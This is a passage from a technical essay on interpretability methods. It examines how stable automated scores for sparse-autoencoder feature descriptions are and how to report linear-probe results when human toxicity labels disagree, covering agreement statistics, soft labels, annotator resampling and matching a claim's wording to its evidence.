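| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked words fit the description | AUROC |
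| Purity | Rates how clearly each text expresses the concept | Whether texts that express it have the highest activations |

They used about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The texts came from the Pile (mixed text used to train the autoencoders), general web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. To test the effect of sampling, they drew five random sets of ten texts from each feature's 100 most activating texts. They also compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and scored three paraphrases of each description.

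To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance from lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score when the procedure changes. If the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues treat as the threshold for good reliability. They call anything below 0.5 poor. When the ICC is near zero, a feature's score barely predicts what it would score next time. Sampling error can make an estimate slightly negative.

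Researchers also use the ICC for human ratings. In the study by Chouman and colleagues, the ICC for the face model averaged 0.07 for a single rater and was 0.38 for the average of all nine raters, which is still poor.

The table shows the ICC for each score, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
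| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores, so they seem to depend on the description's meaning. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed. However, Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC stayed high for simulation and detection but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

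A low ICC across text collections can come from differences between the texts rather than a fault in the score. For example, a feature for programming terms may be easier to describe from code than from Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and the general web pages, where specialised features are a less likely cause.

The random draws are the most troubling case, because a researcher would normally make one draw and never see the others. But detection's low ICC across draws may come as much from features having similar scores as from large changes in any one feature's score. Each detection score was based on ten activating texts and ten others, so one answer changed it by 0.05, and the standard deviation of the features' scores within each draw was only 0.05 to 0.06. The nine evaluators' ratings posed the same problem, because they differed little from one explanation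 to another.

Simulation scores varied widely between draws, apparently not just because each draw used different texts for each feature. With more than 200 features, random sampling should move the average by only a few hundredths, but the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus. The same two draws produced the lowest and highest averages on both models. Something about each draw must have affected all the features together, perhaps the order in which the scorer saw the texts.

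### Comparing autoencoders and choosing features

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices about the procedure cause more variation in scores than differences between the three kinds of autoencoder they compared. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 50% of the variation to the draw, 38% to the text collection and 2% to the kind of autoencoder in their appendix. The percentages in the main text are somewhat different, but the autoencoder's share is small in both. That share was largest for detection on Apertus, at 11% or 15% depending on which set of figures is used, and the text collection alone accounted for several times as much.

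Autoencoders may still be comparable despite these percentages, because comparisons average over many features and noise in individual scores mostly cancels out. Averaging doesn't remove a shift that affects every feature, however. On Pythia, average simulation scores for the three kinds of autoencoder ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, a difference less than a quarter as large as the gap between draws. If two papers each report one average from one draw, the difference between their averages could easily come from the draws. A single study that scores both autoencoders on the same draws should give a more reliable comparison, because any such shift would affect both.

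The results are worse for researchers who use the scores to pick features. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw were usually all different from the top ten in another, which is no better than picking ten at random each time. A shift of the same size in every feature's score can't explain this, because it would leave their order unchanged. When only the wording of the descriptions changed, about seven of the top ten stayed there.

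A researcher can check for this by repeating the scoring on several draws before relying on it. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend an ICC of at least 0.5 and at least twice as much overlap between the top features as chance would give. They used the same small model as the scorer throughout. A stronger model might score more consistently, but changing the scorer would also add variation that they didn't measure.

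Liu and colleagues compared two strong scorers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, on the same descriptions and evidence. The two models made the same pass-or-fail decision for 87% of descriptions of what a feature promotes, and for 80% of descriptions of how its input and output are connected. DeepSeek's decisions about the connection matched those of the two specialists on 95% and 92.5% of the 40 features, about as often as the specialists matched each other. Those 40 features were chosen to cover the range of scores, so agreement might be lower on an ordinary sample.

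### What a name supports

A feature's name can be reliable even when its simulation score is unstable. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote nearly the same description after all five draws, always mentioning algebraic or mathematical equations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The five descriptions support the claim that the feature activates most strongly on algebra. The 0.73 adds very little support, because a different draw could have given −0.18 for an almost identical description.

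An Apertus feature got a different description from each of four collections of text: headings and titles, physical properties of objects, attributed statements, and assembly language. The descriptions had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82, but each was tested only on the collection it came from, so each may be a fair account of what the feature does there. A researcher could say that the feature responds to assembly language in code, but calling it "the assembly language feature" would be a claim about all text, which the other three descriptions contradict.

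Even when raters, explainers and scores all agree, a feature's name can be wrong. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, discuss a feature that appears to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on words such as "short" and "small". The autoencoder has separate features for those words, and because its training rewards using as few features as possible for each token, the specific feature replaces the general one. This is called feature absorption. Two people who read the top activating texts would both write "starts with S", because the exceptions do not appear there. A detection score could be high and stable for the same reason, since it compares texts that strongly activate the feature with random ones.

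To find such exceptions, someone has to start from the name and test what it predicts. In Liu and colleagues' method, a language model writes new texts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and similar texts that should not. A description passes only if at least 80% of each group behave as predicted. For "starts with S", the first group would need enough common words to include "short" and "small". Researchers can also use this approach to choose between names such as "toxicity" and "profanity", if they test texts that fit only one of them.

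All of this evidence concerns what activates a feature. A feature's name may still mislead someone who wants to use the feature to change a model's behaviour. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, describes one as "Isolation and individualism". Liu and colleagues found that it responds to the word "alone", but that strengthening it makes the model more likely to produce "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Raters could agree completely that the feature is about isolation, but a developer who strengthened it to get a story about solitude might get words like these instead.

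## How to report a result that rests on contested labels

A probe's accuracy, an ablation's effect and a feature's name can all depend on labels that other competent people would have chosen differently. Researchers can't remove that dependence, but they can report it in enough detail for readers to judge how much it affects the result.

Suppose five annotators each label the same 1,000 comments as toxic or not toxic. A researcher then tests a linear probe on one layer of a model against the majority label for each comment.

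| Vote | Comments | Majority says toxic | Probe matches majority | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 600 | 120 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| 4–1 | 250 | 100 | 84% | 79% to 89% |
| 3–2 | 150 | 80 | 60% | 52% to 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 87.6% | 86% to 90% |

### State the standard and publish every label

Researchers should first publish the annotation standard, meaning the full instructions and any unwritten rules the annotators adopted, such as how to treat swearing between friends. James also recommends publishing examples of ambiguous items. Readers need to know who the annotators were, how they were trained and how much time they had. Tight deadlines can encourage superficial judgements, which may raise agreement for the wrong reason.

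The published data should have one row per label, with the comment, the label and a code for the annotator. Each annotator should have the same code throughout. Vote counts alone show that annotators split three to two on a comment, but not whether the same two people were always in the minority.

Researchers have often left this information out. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, examined machine-learning papers that classified tweets. Of 74 papers whose authors had collected new human labels, 18 gave no information about who the annotators were, and only eight linked to the labelled data. In 37 papers, several people had labelled the same items, and 26 of those papers reported agreement. These figures may not reflect current practice in interpretability research.

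### Report agreement for each label

In the example, pairs of annotators agree on 81% of comments. Fleiss's kappa is 0.55, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.59 from resampling the comments. When one annotator calls a comment toxic, another agrees 69% of the time (66% to 72%), which is the most important figure for a claim about toxicity. The rate for "not toxic" is 86% (85% to 88%).

The pattern of votes can also show whether random slips explain the disagreement. If every annotator made random slips at one fixed rate, 81% agreement would produce about 570 unanimous comments, 340 split four to one and 90 split three to two. The example has 150 comments split three to two, so some comments must be more divisive than others. Those comments may be ambiguous, or the annotators may hold different standards.

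### Score each level of agreement separately

The overall 87.6% combines an excellent result on unanimous comments with a result barely above chance on comments with the closest votes. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern for ChaosNLI, where models were almost perfect on high-agreement items and at chance on low-agreement items.

Each score needs a baseline from the same comments. Always answering "not toxic" would match 80% of the unanimous labels, so the probe's 96% is only 16 points above the baseline. The researcher should also report scores separately for each label within each agreement level. In *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on predicting annotators' disagreement, one set of results for high-agreement items was 84% correct for one label and 45% for the other.

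The probe's 60% on the closest votes is hard to interpret without knowing why those votes were close. Suppose people in general divide 60–40 over each of these comments. When a panel of five splits three to two, the majority picks the more popular label only 60% of the time. A probe that always predicted the more popular label would also score 60%, so the example's probe could be doing as well as possible. But if the votes were close because annotators made random slips, the majority would be right about 89% of the time, and 60% would be a poor result.

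### Combine the labels in other ways

Majority vote is one of several rules for turning annotations into a label. The next table keeps the probe's predictions fixed and varies how many annotators must call a comment toxic for it to count as toxic. The figures are based on the assumption that, at each level of annotator agreement, the probe matches the majority equally often whether the majority label is toxic or non-toxic.

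| Toxic votes required | Comments counted as toxic | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 76.0% |
| 2 | 370 | 86.2% |
| 3 (majority) | 300 | 87.6% |
| 4 | 220 | 86.0% |
| 5 | 120 | 79.2% |

The score hardly changes if the rule requires two or four votes, so the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold. The lower scores at the extremes are partly an artefact of training the probe to predict the majority label. Retraining it under each rule would show whether the layer contains enough information to predict those labels too. The probe scores 83.0% against the label of one randomly chosen annotator.

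A statistical model can also combine the votes. In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) assumed that each natural language inference item has one true label and estimated how people vote on items with each true label. If 60 people choose "neutral", 40 choose "contradiction" and nobody chooses "entailment", the model's label is contradiction, because a truly neutral item would usually get some votes for entailment. The model assigned a different label to 16.7% of the items with a neutral majority. The method is less suitable for toxicity, where a single true label may not exist.

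### Resample both comments and annotators

The intervals so far allow for a different sample of comments, but they treat the five annotators as fixed. To allow for different annotators too, the researcher can redraw 1,000 comments and five annotators, both with replacement, and recalculate the majority labels and the score. The same draw of annotators should apply to every comment, because someone who is strict about one comment is probably strict about others.

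In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how the method of sampling annotators affects the p-value. They compared a simulated model that answered like the annotators with one whose answers they had randomly altered 30% of the time. On the DICES safety conversations, with 5,000 labels, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they used the same draw of annotators for every conversation. It fell to 0.019 when they drew annotators separately for each conversation, which overstates the certainty.

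In another dataset, all 20 comments in each batch had the same annotators. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 labels when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them. This kind of analysis is possible only if the dataset identifies the annotators.

Five annotators are too few for a dependable interval of this kind, since an average redraw contains only 3.4 different people. The researcher can also score the probe against the majority label from each possible panel of three. The example has ten such panels, and the probe's average score across them is 86.7%. The researcher should report the lowest and highest scores too, because a wide range would show that the result depends on who served on the panel.

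### Write the claim

These data support a claim such as "On comments from this source, a linear probe on layer 12 predicts the majority label of five annotators who followed the published rule. It matches 96% of unanimous labels, 84% of 4–1 labels and 60% of 3–2 labels (95% interval 52% to 68%)."

These results don't support the claim that "Layer 12 computes toxicity and identifies it with 88% accuracy, even in borderline cases." The experiment didn't test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, or whether the probe responds to something that accompanies toxicity. The phrase "even in borderline cases" is also wrong, because 88% is the probe's accuracy across all comments and it scored 60% on the borderline ones.

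### Score against soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each label, so a four-to-one vote for "toxic" becomes 0.8 toxic and 0.2 not toxic. To score a probe against soft labels, the researcher needs it to produce probabilities, as logistic regression does. A direction found by subtracting averages gives only a score, which the researcher must convert to a probability using labelled comments that are not in the test set.

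Cross-entropy is the most common soft score:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of annotators who chose label $c$, and $q_c$ is the probability the probe assigns to it. Manhattan distance instead adds up the absolute differences between $p_c$ and $q_c$. Suppose two probes give different probabilities for the comment with the four-to-one vote.

| Probability of "toxic" | Matches majority | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
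|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The two probes score the same on accuracy, but the first does better on both soft scores (lower is better). Even a probe that output 0.80 would have a cross-entropy of 0.50, because the annotators disagree. Subtracting that minimum gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0.007 for the first probe and 0.43 for the second. KL divergence is zero for a perfect match, so it is easier to compare between datasets than cross-entropy.

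Cross-entropy heavily penalises a probe that gives almost no probability to a label someone chose, so one annotator's slip can have a large effect on the score. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a later competition on learning from disagreement, replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance, or with Wasserstein distance for ordered scales. Wasserstein distance also counts how far apart the labels are, so predicting 4 when people chose 5 is penalised less than predicting 1.

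Some studies measure whether a model is least certain where people are most divided. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, correlate the variance of predicted labels with the variance of human ones. They point out that a prediction of 0.8 has the same variance as a human share of 0.2, even though the two favor opposite labels. Reports that use this correlation therefore also need a measure of the distance between the predicted and human label distributions.

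A claim about how annotators' opinions divide needs a distributional measure, but accuracy is the natural score for a claim about the majority label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* argues that distributional measures must replace ordinary ones when disagreement isn't error, which is too strict for majority-label claims.

### How many annotators each item needs

A soft label from a small panel is a rough estimate. If people in general split 60–40 over a comment, the share in a panel of five will be off by about 17 percentage points on average. With 25 annotators the average error is about 8 points, and with 100 it is about 4. Even a perfect probe would appear to make errors of these sizes when scored against these labels.

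Gruber and colleagues found that the boundaries between their estimated classes were unstable with five labels per item, fairly stable with 25, and improved little beyond 50. The items had been chosen because people had disagreed about them, so ordinary items may need fewer labels.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between two models to find the best way to divide a fixed number of labels between items and annotators. For every dataset they tried, at least one measure could separate the models with a total of 1,000 labels or fewer, almost always with more than ten labels per item. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the best division depends on the measure. Extra items help more when the score is accuracy against the majority, which is consistent with Dorner and Hardt's advice, while scores that concern the range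 of opinion benefit more from extra annotators.

A thousand labels are too few to detect small differences, such as those between neighbouring layers. In the bootstrap study described above, Pandita and colleagues also ran a test in which they altered 20% of the weaker model's answers instead of 30%. In that test, even 50,000 labels didn't reveal a significant difference in accuracy on DICES with one draw of annotators for every conversation.

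A researcher with a limited budget could have five people label all 1,000 comments and 20 more label a random 100 of them. That adds 2,000 labels to the original 5,000. The researcher can then compute accuracy on the full set and use the 100 comments, which have 25 labels each, to get a much better idea of how opinion divides.

### Training on soft labels

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares soft labels with majority labels for training small classifiers on fixed outputs from larger networks, a design close to probing.

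| Dataset | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Fall in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 16% |
| Ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 32% |

Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount only for natural language inference, while KL divergence fell significantly on all three datasets. The paper reports an average fall of 32%, but that is the figure for images alone, and the average of the three is 20%. Some of the improvement may reflect less extreme probabilities, which recalibrating a classifier trained on majority labels can also produce.

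Collecting more labels can also correct a wrong gold label, and that improvement is easy to mistake for a benefit of soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They collected about six new labels per image for handwritten digits and for deliberately ambiguous digits generated by a model, then trained three small networks.

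On the ambiguous digits that people disagreed about, switching from the old labels to the new majority labels raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 points, and switching from those to soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3 points. Soft labels also reduced KL divergence on these images by about 40% or more. Six labels give only a rough estimate for any one image, but they were enough for useful training because errors in individual soft labels partly cancel over a training set.

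Soft labels don't always improve classification. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), training on single labels gave the best F1, while training on soft labels gave probabilities closer to the share of annotators who chose each label.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an image classifier on one vote per image at a time. With five votes per image, this lowered cross-entropy from 0.586 to between 0.556 and 0.565, depending on how they chose the vote. With the full set of votes, the two approaches performed equally well. The small gain may not carry over to linear probes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that drawing votes at random has the same average objective as training on the shares, and a linear probe trained by logistic regression should reach nearly the same solution either way.

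### When a soft label misleads

Suppose three of the five annotators always label swearing between friends as toxic and the other two never do. Every such comment gets a soft label of 0.6. A probe that outputs 0.6 for these comments gets the best possible soft score, although none of the annotators is unsure about any of them. The 0.6 depends on the mix of annotators on the panel and would change with a different mix.

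The individual labels can show whether some annotators apply a different standard. With five annotators, ten different pairs could form the minority in a three-to-two vote. If the splits didn't depend on who the annotators were, each pair would be the minority in about 15 of the 150 three-to-two votes. If one pair is the minority in 90 of them, those two probably apply a different standard. The researcher should read the comments to identify that standard, then report the probe's score against each group's labels separately, as in the earlier test of two standards.

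When the annotators don't form clear groups, the researcher can predict each person's labels. The 2025 competition had a separate task for this, and *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes one of its measures, the share of individual labels that a system gets wrong. To use such a score, the researcher needs enough labels from each person to reveal that person's standard.

### Match the wording to the evidence

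| Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "Predicts the majority label of these annotators" | Accuracy on new items at each level of agreement, with the standard and individual labels published |
| "Predicts how these annotators divide" | A soft score better than that of a constant prediction, with enough annotators per item |
| "Predicts the labels people give under this rule" | A similar result with new annotators, and an interval that allows for the choice of annotators |
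| "Tracks toxicity as this rule defines it" | Little change in the score when only a nuisance changes, and a better match with this rule than with rival rules where they conflict |
| "This feature responds to toxic comments" | A description that is stable across samples of text and predicts the feature's response to new texts |
| "The model uses this direction when it writes insults" | Ablation or patching with a larger effect than random directions, and a grader that is equally accurate before and after |
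| "Computes toxicity" | Evidence that the name is right for a stated standard, evidence that the model uses the information, and experiments showing how earlier components produce it from the text |

The example supports only the first wording. A study doesn't have to establish the rows in order, because it can show that a direction affects insults without settling what to call that direction. The common wording "Toxicity is decodable from layer 12" omits whose labels the probe predicts, and adding "as labelled by these annotators" corrects it.

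### Datasets with only gold labels

Many older datasets store only one label per item, so the individual votes are lost. The best remedy is to have several people relabel a random sample under the original instructions, without seeing the gold label or the probe's answer. The share of labels that change can vary greatly between datasets. Relabelling changed the majority label for about 3% of the ordinary handwritten digits that Pavlovic and colleagues studied, but about 33% of the ambiguous ones, whose original labels came from a model.

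The relabeled sample must include items that the probe got right, because rechecking only its apparent mistakes can never lower its score. Suppose a probe matches 880 of 1,000 gold labels, and the researcher relabels 150 of the matches and all 120 mismatches. The new majority label contradicts the gold label for 5% of the relabeled matches and 40% of the mismatches. With two possible labels, the corrected score is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.40 = 88.4%, close to the original 88%. If the researcher had rechecked only the mismatches, the score would have risen to 92.8%.

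A researcher who can't get new labels can assume an error rate for the gold labels and report what that rate implies for the score. The table does this for a score of 88% with two labels.

| Assumed share of wrong gold labels | True accuracy if errors are random | Range if errors may have a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.6% | 86% to 90% |
| 5% | 92.2% | 83% to 93% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 78% to 98% |

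The middle column uses the random-error model from earlier. It should never appear alone, because it always makes a probe that scores above 50% look better. The researcher also has to justify the assumed error rate, for example with a relabelling study of similar text.

The easiest option is to narrow the claim. A researcher can always report that a probe predicts the labels in a named dataset. Readers who know how the dataset's creators produced the labels can then judge how useful the result is.

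### Costs and objections

Five labels for each of 1,000 comments take about 28 hours of work at 20 seconds per label. Many projects can afford that, but not five labels for each comment in a training set of half a million. The test set needs multiple labels most, because the reported score comes from it. Paying a flat rate per item is a poor way to save money, since James notes that it can reward speed over accuracy.

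Two people agree 52% of the time about a comment that divides opinion 60–40, so if researchers collect two labels per comment and ask more people only when the two differ, more than half of such comments will look settled. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) also uses few labels per comment, but combines them with the annotators' stated confidence to build soft labels. Confidence helps with ambiguous comments but is less useful when annotators' standards differ, since people on both sides may be completely sure.

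Language models can supply labels cheaply, but Ni and colleagues found that on items that divided annotators, reasoning models came closer to how human votes were split than comparable models without reasoning in only 18% of comparisons. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. On the same items, asking a model to estimate the split directly worked better than sampling its answer repeatedly in 98% of comparisons. A researcher who uses a model this way should still check its estimates against a sample of human votes.

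Some researchers prefer to drop contested items, which can be reasonable. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* uses ordinary scores such as F1 on test items with high agreement, where the true label is fairly certain. In the running example, this would raise the probe's score from 87.6% to 96%, but the claim would cover only 600 of the 1,000 comments. The researcher should give that share next to the score, because a developer who plans to run the probe on all incoming comments needs to know that the score excludes the other 400.

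A more fundamental objection is that a probe's usefulness matters more than its name. A developer who wants to send risky comments to human moderators may not care whether the probe tracks toxicity, as long as the moderators see the right comments. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* makes the related point that soft scores measure whether a model's probabilities match people's, not whether the model leads to good decisions.

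For a claim about one task, this objection is largely right. The researcher can call the probe "probe 7" and report how many harmful comments it catches and how many harmless ones it sends to moderators. But someone still has to decide which comments were harmful and how serious each kind of mistake is, and people may disagree about both. As with the "desperate" vector, the name also matters once anyone uses the probe outside the original task.
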